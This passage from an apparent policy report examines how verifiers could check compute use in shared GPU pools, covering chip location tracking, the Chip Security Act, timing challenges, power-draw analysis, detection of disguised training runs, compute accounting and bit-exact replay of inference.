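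Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 as an optional service. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies specialising in renting out accelerators) outside the US to use it. The software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

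The requirement could give Nvidia a record of how heavily accelerators are used in many foreign pools. A regulator could compare that record with an operator's own reports, but would still need the operator's scheduling logs to work out how much each tenant used.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to making some form of location check compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to secure advanced chips against diversion to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. In early December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it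 had not yet voted on this one.

The Chip Security Act may not lead to signal-based location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". Periodic on-site audits would qualify, as would signals from the chip. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that operators could prepare for regular inspections. The Super Micro case suggests this risk is real.

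Chip makers have publicly opposed the act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

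Nvidia also worries that foreign customers would stop trusting its products. Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, and Transformer links their concern to the proposed tracking law. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors, and argued that adding either would be a bad idea. Critics of the proposed law also say that compulsory tracking could push buyers towards Chinese competitors such as Huawei.

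Supporters reply that the act requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and that a delay-based check does not expose the data a chip is processing. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that China depends on American chips and is trying to get them illegally. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants every exported chip tagged so that officials can tell which country it goes to.

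The industry's claim that tracking is infeasible is hard to maintain now that Nvidia plans to require its own customers to use location software. The concern about trust is more serious, and it applies even more strongly to on-chip metering because usage records are commercially sensitive. To address it, Petrie and Aarne would have the guarantee processor check the rules locally and release only a signed result. Foreign buyers would still have to trust that the device did nothing else, so Petrie and Aarne want its design to be open to inspection.

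## Measurements that do not rely on the chip's own reports

A verifier also has reason to distrust a monitoring device inside the operator's machines, because the operator physically controls it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever controls the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on today's accelerators, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) adds that a reading may be genuine but come from a different job.

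*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a verifier could avoid relying on the chip's own reports by using separate devices, such as sensors attached to the accelerators and trusted chips that analyse the readings. The verifier could measure how much electricity an accelerator uses, look for patterns in that use, or time how long the accelerator takes to solve a puzzle. Researchers tested all three methods in 2026, mostly on single accelerators or in simulations.

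### Timed challenges

In a timed challenge, the verifier sends the accelerator a puzzle and measures how long the answer takes. The puzzle contains fresh random numbers, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. A late answer suggests that the accelerator was busy with something else or did not have the necessary data readily available. Monfared and colleagues built four probes of this kind.

| Probe | What the accelerator has to do | What slows it down |
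|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try inputs until one produces a small enough hash | Other programs using the general-purpose circuits or the memory |
| Delay function | Complete a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result | Other programs using the general-purpose circuits |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large tables of random numbers | Other programs using the tensor cores |
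| Memory residency | Hash data from a large block that should be in its own memory | Having to fetch the data from elsewhere |

The time needed to solve a proof-of-work puzzle depends partly on luck, so the verifier needs many answers before it can recognise a slowdown. The delay function's running time is much more predictable. Matrix multiplication is the most relevant to AI because it uses the tensor cores.

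Monfared and colleagues ran these puzzles while language models were using the same GPU. On a T4, a small and fairly old GPU, a model with 7 billion parameters delayed the proof-of-work answers more than one with 1.1 billion. Larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix puzzle on an H100. The delays show that something else is competing for the chip, but not whose program it is or how many operations it performed.

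The first three probes have to run continuously, so they use extra power and noticeably slow down the customers' work. The memory-residency test runs only occasionally and has almost no effect on power or speed. It works as follows:

1. The verifier fills a large part of the accelerator's memory with random data, which nobody can compress.
2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, it sends a fresh random number.
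3. The accelerator calculates a hash from that number and the stored data. Each step determines which piece of data the next step needs, so the accelerator can't fetch the pieces ahead of time.
4. The verifier checks both the answer and the time it took.

If the data is somewhere else, it has to cross a link to reach the accelerator. The extra delay is roughly

Δ*T* ≈ *S* / *B*,

where *S* is the amount of data and *B* is the bandwidth of the link. On an H100 with 60 GB of challenge data, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory than when it was in the accelerator's own. The two groups of answers were easy to tell apart. However, Monfared and colleagues did not set a formal cut-off or calculate how often the test would give a wrong result.

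The formula also shows why the margin narrows when accelerators can reach other memory quickly. The table applies the formula to the bandwidths of several kinds of hardware described earlier.

| Where the 60 GB is stored | Bandwidth | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|
| The H100's own high-bandwidth memory | 3,400 GB per second | 0.02 seconds |
| Another GPU in the server, over fast links | 600 GB per second | 0.10 seconds |
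| The processor's memory in a Grace Hopper | 450 GB per second | 0.13 seconds |
| A CXL memory pool | 20 GB per second | 3.0 seconds |

The test should therefore detect data in today's CXL pools easily, but the margin for data on a neighbouring GPU is less than a tenth of a second. Real margins may be narrower still. An H100's PCIe link would need about 0.9 seconds to carry 60 GB, so a gap of around 350 milliseconds suggests the test fetches only part of the data. A verifier who sends challenges over the internet must also allow for changes in network delay, which can reach tens of milliseconds.

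Monfared and colleagues compared only two memory layouts, the accelerator's own memory and memory reserved in its host. They did not test a CXL pool, the memory of another accelerator in the same rack, or an accelerator that MIG had divided among tenants. They also propose using tiny rounding differences to identify which model of GPU produced an answer. This could rule out a different model as the source, but not another GPU of the same model, and a pool may contain thousands of those.

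A successful test shows that the challenge data was occupying memory and keeping other programs from using it. The test therefore best suits accelerators that the operator says are idle. If the operator declared 1,000 of the example pool's accelerators idle for the month, their unused capacity would be 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and random memory tests would help to support the claim that they were idle. On a busy accelerator, the test takes up memory that customers need. An 80 GB H100 holding 60 GB of challenge data has room for at most a 10-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format, which defeats the purpose of a system like Aegaeon that keeps several models ready on each chip.

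### Estimating operations from total power

A meter on the power supply takes up no memory and does not interrupt customers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 accelerators like the H100 at about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice a customer of that size, but could not tell from its power use alone that it was running AI. A verifier who knows what the building contains still has to convert energy into operations.

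Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe an accelerator's power as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀,

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation needs, and *P*₀ is everything else, such as idle power and cooling. If *r* were constant, a verifier could subtract *P*₀ and divide by *r* to find the number of operations. But *r* changes with the job, because a chip uses energy mainly when its transistors switch, and some operations switch many more transistors than others.

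They measured this on an A100 by running one matrix multiplication with 60 combinations of settings.

| What changes | Effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating point | 13.5 times |
| The values of the numbers | 1.9 times |
| Whether the data is in the chip's cache | 1.04 times |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 times (estimated, not measured) |

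Multiplying wide numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying narrow ones. Multiplying constantly changing values switches many more transistors than multiplying zeros. Fetching data from further away also takes energy, though it made little difference here because the program did a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in jobs limited by memory, which would include many jobs that rely on pooled memory.

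Measured energy use ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The same amount of energy could therefore correspond to about 25 times as many operations in one job as in another.

Kimpson and colleagues summarise the resulting uncertainty with a number they call β. It is the largest amount of undeclared work that the power readings can't rule out, as a fraction of the work the machine could do at full speed in the same period. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. Two limits then apply. Undeclared work needs energy that the declared work can't account for, and it has to fit into time that the declared work leaves free. β is the smaller of

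[*h*(*r*₂ − *r*₁) + Δ*P*₀ / *F*ₘₐₓ] / *r*₀ and (1 − *h*)*γ*.

- *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses.
- *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the lowest and highest energy per operation that the declared work might have needed.
- Δ*P*₀ is the uncertainty about idle power and other overheads, and *F*ₘₐₓ is the chip's peak speed.
- *r*₀ is the lowest energy an undeclared operation could need.
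- *γ* compares the chip's peak speed in the format of the undeclared work with its peak in the declared format.

For declared work in a 16-bit format, the A100 measurements give *r*₁ = 1.10, *r*₂ = 2.19 and *r*₀ = 0.51 picojoules, with 41.2 watts of uncertainty about overheads. Heavier declared use increases the energy uncertainty but reduces the free time. The worst case is at 42% utilisation, where the two limits are equal at 1.16. The result can exceed 1 because β is measured in units of 16-bit capacity, and the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

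The figure of 1.16 is a cautious upper limit, because one real job might not combine all the extreme values. To find out how much of the uncertainty is real, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs that used almost the same energy, and found that the amount of work differed by up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

Extra information makes β much smaller. The table converts the results into FLOP for the example pool, which could perform 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP in the month. The conversion is only an illustration, since the measurements come from individual A100s.

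| What the verifier knows or assumes, added step by step | β | Undeclared work it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work's number format | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The declared work's energy per operation, from re-running it | 0.34 | 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Any undeclared work resembles one of two tested language-model workloads | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The accelerators were active throughout, so their overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

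With only the meter and the number format, the verifier could not rule out undeclared work of three times the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. All the added information reduces the undeclared work that could go undetected to about 15% of what the pool executed. This rules out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP within the month, but not a contribution to a longer run.

The lower figures depend on conditions that a verifier can't yet meet. Re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier also knows what clock speed the operator's chip ran at, and no method of checking that is ready for use. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues also assumed, rather than measured, how closely energy figures from a verifier's own hardware would match the operator's. Four A100s of the same type agreed to within 2–3%, but different generations of chip would probably differ more.

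The laboratory experiments also used the A100's built-in energy counter in place of an outside meter. An outside meter would include power-conversion losses and some cooling, which would make β larger. The weak result without extra information is still convincing because the paired runs directly show much of the uncertainty.

### Recognising training from its power pattern

Total energy is a poor measure of how much work an accelerator did, but changes in its power draw can show what kind of work it was. Each training cycle ends with an update to the model's weights. The update mostly moves data through memory, so it uses less power than the rest of the cycle and causes a recognisable dip in power.

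Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings per second. They collected 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They used labelled recordings to build a classifier that distinguishes training, inference and other work. It was 97% accurate, including on language models that were not in those recordings. Accuracy barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256, so a much slower and cheaper recorder might be enough.

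They then made 680 recordings of training that they had altered to look like inference, using four kinds of disguise. They tested the classifier on each kind after giving it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the dip during updates raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

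Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a similar classifier on a wider range of hardware, using 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. It identified training with 98.2% accuracy and did almost as well on types of GPU that were missing from its examples. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises it had not seen before. The method reads the GPU's own counters once a second, so it works only if the hardware protects those counters from tampering. It therefore cannot replace an outside sensor, but the results suggest that training looks similar on many types of chip.

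Even a small error rate causes many false alarms in a large pool. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of the non-training 30-second samples as training. If tenant B used its 5,000 accelerators only to serve customers, the classifier would wrongly flag about 150 of them at any time. A verifier would have to wait for repeated flags on the same accelerator before investigating.

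Putting a sensor on every accelerator would also be a large job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter for a whole building could be enough. Accelerators that train a model together all compute at once and then all exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. The exact pace drifts, and the paper's software tracks it.

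In simulations, the software detected training in at least 96% of five-minute periods, with false alarms in 1% of periods without a large training run. The meter needs at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second, which is much less demanding than 10 million readings per second. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of disguising the pattern, and only one greatly reduced detection. Against the strongest form of that disguise, the software still caught 87% of the runs within a day. In a small experiment, this kind of disguise increased the compute needed for training by 93% to 267%.

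These results are promising but less certain than those from the H200, because nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre's power supply. The authors based their model of training on published measurements but had to design the model of inference themselves. Software that looks for a regular cycle can also react to other regular work. The authors give the example of servers that only process prompts, which is how Aegaeon uses some of its GPUs.

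### Comparing power with recordings of declared work

A classifier needs examples of training workloads and may fail on workloads its examples did not cover. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that does not need examples of forbidden work. The verifier first records the current that an accelerator draws during the work its operator has declared, then looks for later deviations from that recording.

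Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, all with a single language model of 168 million parameters. Software divided the recordings into five-second windows and gave each a score for how unusual it was. A second set of recordings of declared work determined the threshold for a suspicious score. The monitor raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows were suspicious.

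One day of recordings contained short episodes of training within ordinary text generation. The monitor found all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3 seconds. These episodes lasted from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Most of those 8.8 hours were idle time. The monitor recorded less than half an hour of declared text generation, which is too little to establish the false-alarm rate. It raised no alarms in that time, but the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for a single accelerator, but the same rate across 10,000 accelerators would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

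The method also depends on a sound reference. If the reference leaves out some of the declared work, the monitor may raise constant false alarms. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. The verifier can at least see this failure. But if the reference includes training, whether by accident or deliberately, the monitor may not raise any alarm during later training.

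Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and spread them over several days. When the reference came from a few minutes on one day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors should also periodically run known examples of training to check that the monitor still detects it. These examples should resemble the declared work as closely as possible, because a faulty monitor may still recognise obvious training.

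Kimpson compared this approach with a classifier trained on recordings from the same H200. The classifier also found all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms during the half-hour of text generation. The classifier was better at ignoring programs unrelated to AI, whereas the reference-based monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time the GPU ran such programs undeclared. Those alarms were correct because the work was undeclared, but they show that an alarm is not evidence of training.

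Classifiers trained elsewhere were less reliable. On Kimpson's recordings, one of the two versions Gargiulo and Kulp had published labelled all prompt processing as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed some training that the first had caught. A verifier could not have predicted from the original 97% accuracy which of these problems would occur. The reference-based method therefore seems more dependable if the operator is willing to declare all its work and let inspectors record it.

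### How a changing mix of tenants affects the results

In the total-energy method, β limits how many undeclared operations could have run, whatever their purpose, while the pattern-based methods indicate what kind of work ran but not how many operations it took. If tenant B served twice as many customers as it had declared, the current pattern could look normal even though the number of operations had doubled. But a current alarm could reveal a few seconds of undeclared work that would be too small to show up in the month's energy total.

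Neither method identifies the tenant, and dividing the measured power among tenants is hard even when they are all honest.

Sharing also makes β less precise. The verifier needs the number format and utilisation of the declared work, and these change whenever the tenants change. If the records don't show which format each tenant used, the energy per operation could vary 25-fold instead of twofold.

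The amount of undeclared work that a verifier can't exclude also depends on how the tenants are placed. Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for a whole data centre, but applying their single-chip formula to each accelerator gives a rough estimate. If A and B use separate accelerators, each with its own meter, β is 0.80 for A's chips and 0.69 for B's, and the verifier can't exclude about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared work in total. If the tenants take turns on every accelerator, so that each chip averages 40% utilisation, β is 1.11 for all of them and the total rises to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the declared work is the same. A verifier with reliable records of when each turn began and ended could apply the formula to each turn separately and recover the lower figure, but those records come from the operator's scheduling software.

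Reference recordings become harder to make as the number of workloads grows. Kimpson tested one small model, while Alibaba's trial of Aegaeon served 47 models. If two of those models ran side by side on separate MIG instances, a sensor on the chip's power cable would measure their combined current, and there are 1,081 possible pairs. Aegaeon can also switch models about every three seconds, so a five-second window would usually contain work for more than one model. The verifier might not need to record every combination, since Kimpson's monitor learned three kinds of work at once, but nobody has tested how far this extends.

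A more basic difficulty arises when A may train models, B may only serve customers, and they share accelerators. The reference has to include A's training, so the monitor would probably accept similar training by B. A building-wide meter has the same weakness, because it would detect A's training all month without showing whether B was training too.

Rollouts make training even harder to distinguish from inference, because they count as training compute but use the hardware much as serving customers does. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson recorded rollouts. A sensor that detected every weight update would still miss the accelerators that only generated training data.

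An operator could make both kinds of measurement more useful by reserving separate accelerators, with their own meters and reference recordings, for tenants who may train models. The operator would lose some of the savings from pooling, because other tenants' work could no longer run on those accelerators when they are idle.

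## Checking that the totals add up

A verifier that can't separate A's work from B's can still check whether declared work accounts for everything the pool did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls this compute accounting. The verifier establishes how much computing the facility did, or could have done, then subtracts the declared work it has checked and the accelerators' confirmed idle time, which leaves a residual. If the residual is too small for a forbidden training run, no such run took place on those accelerators in that period.

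Checking the totals tests whether all of the pool's use is explained. This suits pooled hardware better than tracking who used each chip, because a job adds the same amount to the facility's total whether it stays on one accelerator or moves between ten in an hour.

Idle time is easiest to confirm when the accelerators are switched off. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking the data centre's power draw and backup generators, perhaps with thermal imaging. But a pool's operator wants spare accelerators ready for the next surge of requests, so most will stay switched on. Confirming that those are idle requires another test, such as filling their memory with random data.

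### Three ways to compare the totals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three methods that use sensors outside the chip.

| Method | Total | What declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Accelerator-hours in use | The hours that the declared work would take at the best achievable utilisation |
| Estimate operations | Executed operations, estimated from power and other readings | The required operations of the declared work, plus a limited allowance for recomputation |
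| Match physical patterns | Accelerator-hours in use | The hours in which sensor readings match the declared work |

In the first method, the verifier calculates

explained hours = declared required operations / (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation).

The verifier assumes a high utilisation so that an operator can't gain hidden hours by working more efficiently than assumed. Suppose neither tenant in the example pool repeats any work and the verifier assumes 60%. A's 7.78 × 10^24 FLOP then account for all 3.6 million of its hours. B's 2.59 × 10^24 FLOP account for only 1.2 million, leaving 2.4 million hours unexplained, even if B is honest and its chips were waiting for data. Assuming a separate utilisation of 25% for customer service would reduce B's gap to 720,000 hours. The verifier could also help an honest operator reach the assumed efficiency, but that would mean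 sharing technology with a possible rival.

The second method doesn't penalise slow work, but it handles recomputation poorly. If it makes no allowance for the repeated operations, an honest A that recomputes all its activations would leave a quarter of its work, or 1.94 × 10^24 FLOP, unexplained. But a full allowance would let a dishonest A skip the recomputation and use the same capacity for something else. The method suits B better because inference normally involves no recomputation.

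The second method also has a loophole in pools with several types of accelerator. Suppose the power readings from one server fit either 100 units of training or 200 of inference, and those from another fit either 200 of training or 100 of inference. The operator declares 100 units of training on the first server and 100 of inference on the second. If it really ran inference on the first and training on the second, it did 200 units of each and hid 100 of each. The verifier can close this loophole by rejecting a declaration when the same readings would fit more of both kinds of work.

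Kimpson's current monitor is close to the third method. The open question for accounting is whether an operator could fit a declared job into fewer hours while keeping the expected pattern, then use the hours saved.

Scher and Thiergart's version counts accelerator-hours but accepts several kinds of evidence about them. Some evidence, such as a successful re-run of a declared job, shows what the chips did, while other evidence shows what they could not have done. For example, if B's 5,000 accelerators sat in small pods with slow outside links, the verifier could rule out that any of B's 3.6 million hours went to a conventional training run, without knowing their utilisation or whether any work was recomputed. Those pods could still generate rollouts.

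### The inventory behind the total

Each method covers only the accelerators the verifier knows about. Scher and Thiergart propose that operators report where their AI chips are and keep a registry of owners and locations up to date. Inspectors would check the identities of a random sample, and cameras would show whether chips left the building.

If 100 of the example pool's 10,000 accelerators had gone elsewhere, checking 300 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But a sample drawn from the operator's list can't reveal chips that were never on it, so inspectors also have to search the halls and look for power cables that bypass the meters. At A's utilisation, 500 unlisted accelerators would perform 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP in the month. The list should cover physical chips, because MIG can make one chip appear as seven, and it should give the dates on which each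 chip arrived and left.

A worldwide inventory is much less complete. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. It identified the facilities for only 15% of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites. It attributed 1.12 million of the untraced chips to China as a whole, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

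New chips are easier to track than existing ones because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to move existing chips into monitored facilities. Owners could keep control of their chips or sell them to the government, and governments could share the inventory with international verifiers. According to the same document, even secret state projects have probably bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace.

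### Re-running a sample of the declared work

An operator could make the totals match by declaring work that never ran. To deter this, the verifier picks declared jobs at random and repeats part of each one. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The verifier can repeat the training from one checkpoint to see whether it produces the next. For inference, the verifier re-runs a sample of requests. Both checks would run in a small cluster whose machines the verifier supplies and secures, while the operator controls what information leaves the room.

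Reproducing the result does not prove that the operator used as much compute as it declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several ways to inflate the declared figure. An operator could declare the same job more than once, pad its code with calculations that nothing uses, or choose requests whose answers it can predict without running the model. The verifier can search for duplicates, inspect the code and demand intermediate results. Padding seems the hardest to catch.

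Re-running also requires an honest operator's results to be reproducible, and rounding makes this difficult. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums into pieces, so the order of addition can vary with the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the model processes together). If the verifier accepts approximate matches, an operator can add undeclared requests to a batch and blame the differences on rounding.

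### Exact replay of inference

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these rounding differences are predictable in most current inference software. Repeated runs with two widely used packages, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, matched to the last bit when they used the same type of GPU, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among GPUs. Runs on A100s rented from two companies also matched. The exceptions came from software for some compressed models, which adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

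Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding on ordinary processors, so a verifier would not need the operator's type of chip. In tests on parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, the program matched every value from four types of Nvidia GPU, with one exception. With Nvidia's standard mathematics library, about 38% of the values differed for one operation on the H100 with texts of 100 tokens.

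Exact replay matters most for finding hidden requests. When Cankaya compared an A100's results with an H100's without using the emulator, changing the batch size altered the results no more than switching chips did.

Operators would pay little for this. An earlier approach, which forces results to be the same at every batch size, slowed inference by about 20%. Cankaya leaves the serving software unchanged and asks the operator to log the batch size, along with a hash of one intermediate result from late in the calculation. The verifier's cost depends on the size of the sample. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, it finds at least one false record with probability

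1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Checking 3,200 requests gives a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. With 6,000 tokens per request and 100 billion active parameters, checking them takes 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Three large server processors could do this in a day at normal speed, but imitating a GPU's rounding multiplies the work by at least ten. Cankaya's highest estimate, which assumes more and much longer requests, is 275 processors before that multiplication, so the check could need thousands.

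The 96% also depends on how the operator cheats. Cankaya's cost estimate takes the 3,200 requests from 50 batches of 64. If an operator falsified whole batches, the verifier would in effect have only 50 samples, and its chance of detecting a 0.1% falsification rate would fall to about 5%. Taking one request from each of 3,200 batches would solve this. It should add little to the emulator's work, because the content of the other requests in a batch had no effect on the results in Cankaya's tests.

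These results cover inference on Nvidia chips, and the emulator handles only dense models. Some training software still adds numbers in the order they arrive, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses alternatives. In the example pool, B's customer service would therefore be easier to verify exactly than A's training.

### What a pool has to log

Most of the conditions for exact replay stay the same for weeks on a dedicated server, but in a pool they can change while the model is answering a single request.

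| Condition to record | What can change it in a pool |
|---|---|
| Type of accelerator | The scheduler moves the job to a newer or older chip |
| Exact model weights | A model that generates rollouts gets new weights after each training step |
| Division of the model among accelerators | The scheduler gives the job more or fewer chips |
| Software versions | An update reaches some servers before others |
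| Batch size at each step | Other customers' requests join or finish |

The operator needs a placement log with the time of every move. A request in Aegaeon needs at least two entries, one for each GPU that handles it. If an accelerator reads prompts for some requests and writes answers for others in the same step, the log also has to include the stage and length of each request. Cankaya did not report tests on MIG instances. It would be sensible to record the size of these instances too, since it might affect which calculation routine the software uses.

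The batch log needs relatively little storage. If each of the 10,000 accelerators took 40 steps per second all month, the operator would record about 10^12 batch sizes, which would fill about 2 terabytes at two bytes each.

Storing the requests is a bigger problem, because they contain customers' data and some customers pay for a service that keeps none. The objection is privacy rather than cost, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference. Operators could delete the data after a few days, or send the verifier hashes of all requests and keep only the requests the verifier selects. Some mixture-of-experts models make this harder, because the parameters they use for one request depend on the others in the batch. Re-running one customer's request would then require the whole batch, including other customers' requests.

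The verifier should sample work in proportion to the compute it used. Otherwise, an operator could put all its false declarations into a few very large jobs among millions of small requests. The logs also need to include work that produced nothing, such as the rollouts that ROSE cancels, because the accelerators still performed operations for it.

### How much a residual allows

If a tenth of the pool's executed operations remain unexplained after the verifier has done all this, the residual is 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. At that rate, it would take about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

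Ten pools with this same residual would together leave 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained in the month and could reach the threshold in 29 days. Splitting hidden work between pools is most realistic for generating training data, which is easy to divide between sites. To rule out 10^25 FLOP of hidden work in a year, the verifier would have to explain about 92% of the operations in a single pool, and more than 99% across all ten.

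Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. The example pool could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days if it did nothing else. With a residual of a tenth of the pool's capacity, the operator could still reach that total in 290 days, only ten times as long. Meeting their standard would require a residual below 1%.

No current measurement is that precise. Even under its most favourable assumptions, the power method that Kimpson and colleagues tested could miss undeclared work equal to about 15% of what the pool executed. They calculate that a trusted reading of each chip's idle power would roughly halve that share. Counting hours avoids energy estimates, but a tenth of the pool's hours, run at full speed, could supply 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a month and reach the threshold in 116 days.

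A residual can also have innocent causes, such as crashed jobs or poor records. The verifier could first ask for clarification, then investigate particular jobs, and demand a temporary shutdown only if the explanations fail.

### Work that the total can't place

The totals can add up even if the operator has attributed jobs to the wrong accounts. If it moved 2 × 10^24 FLOP from A's account to B's, A's total would drop from 7.78 × 10^24 to 5.78 × 10^24 FLOP and the pool's total would stay the same. Such misattribution matters for enforcing the EU's AI Act against a developer, though it may not matter to a treaty partner that only wants to know whether a forbidden run happened in the building.

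When the verifier finds a violation, it still has to decide whether the operator or the tenant is to blame. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring operators to report violations by their tenants. A report would suggest that the tenant was to blame, while silence would suggest that the operator was involved. But silence is weak evidence by itself, because a small operator might not notice a well-disguised violation.

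Accounting also needs a clear boundary around the facility. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing a device on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the verifier, who could later demand the original data behind any hash and check it against declared work. Jobs could move freely inside the building. The device would make it hard to send out the results of hidden work unnoticed, though it would not prevent the work itself. The design assumes that someone also watches the building for hidden cables and radio links. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration version in a few months.

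This would be much less practical if the memory pool extended beyond the boundary. The operator has to keep the data behind every hash, and one accelerator exchanging 20 gigabytes per second with outside memory would produce 52 petabytes in a month. The boundary should therefore enclose any memory that the accelerators use heavily.

If a job uses accelerators in two facilities, each facility should count only the operations on its own chips. Suppose a training run takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP at each of two facilities. If the operator declares the full 8 × 10^24 at both, it can hide 4 × 10^24 FLOP of other work at each. Verifiers can catch this by comparing the two declarations under a shared job identifier.

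This accounting does not cover undeclared sites. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly the size of the example pool, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 1,000 accelerators at 40% utilisation would perform 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP a month, as much as the unexplained tenth of the pool's compute. Because hidden sites and unexplained compute at known facilities can add up, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests allowing each only half of the overall limit. If that limit is 10^25 FLOP, known facilities are allowed 5 × 10^24 FLOP of unexplained compute. Ten pools, each with a tenth of its compute unexplained, would reach that in about two weeks.
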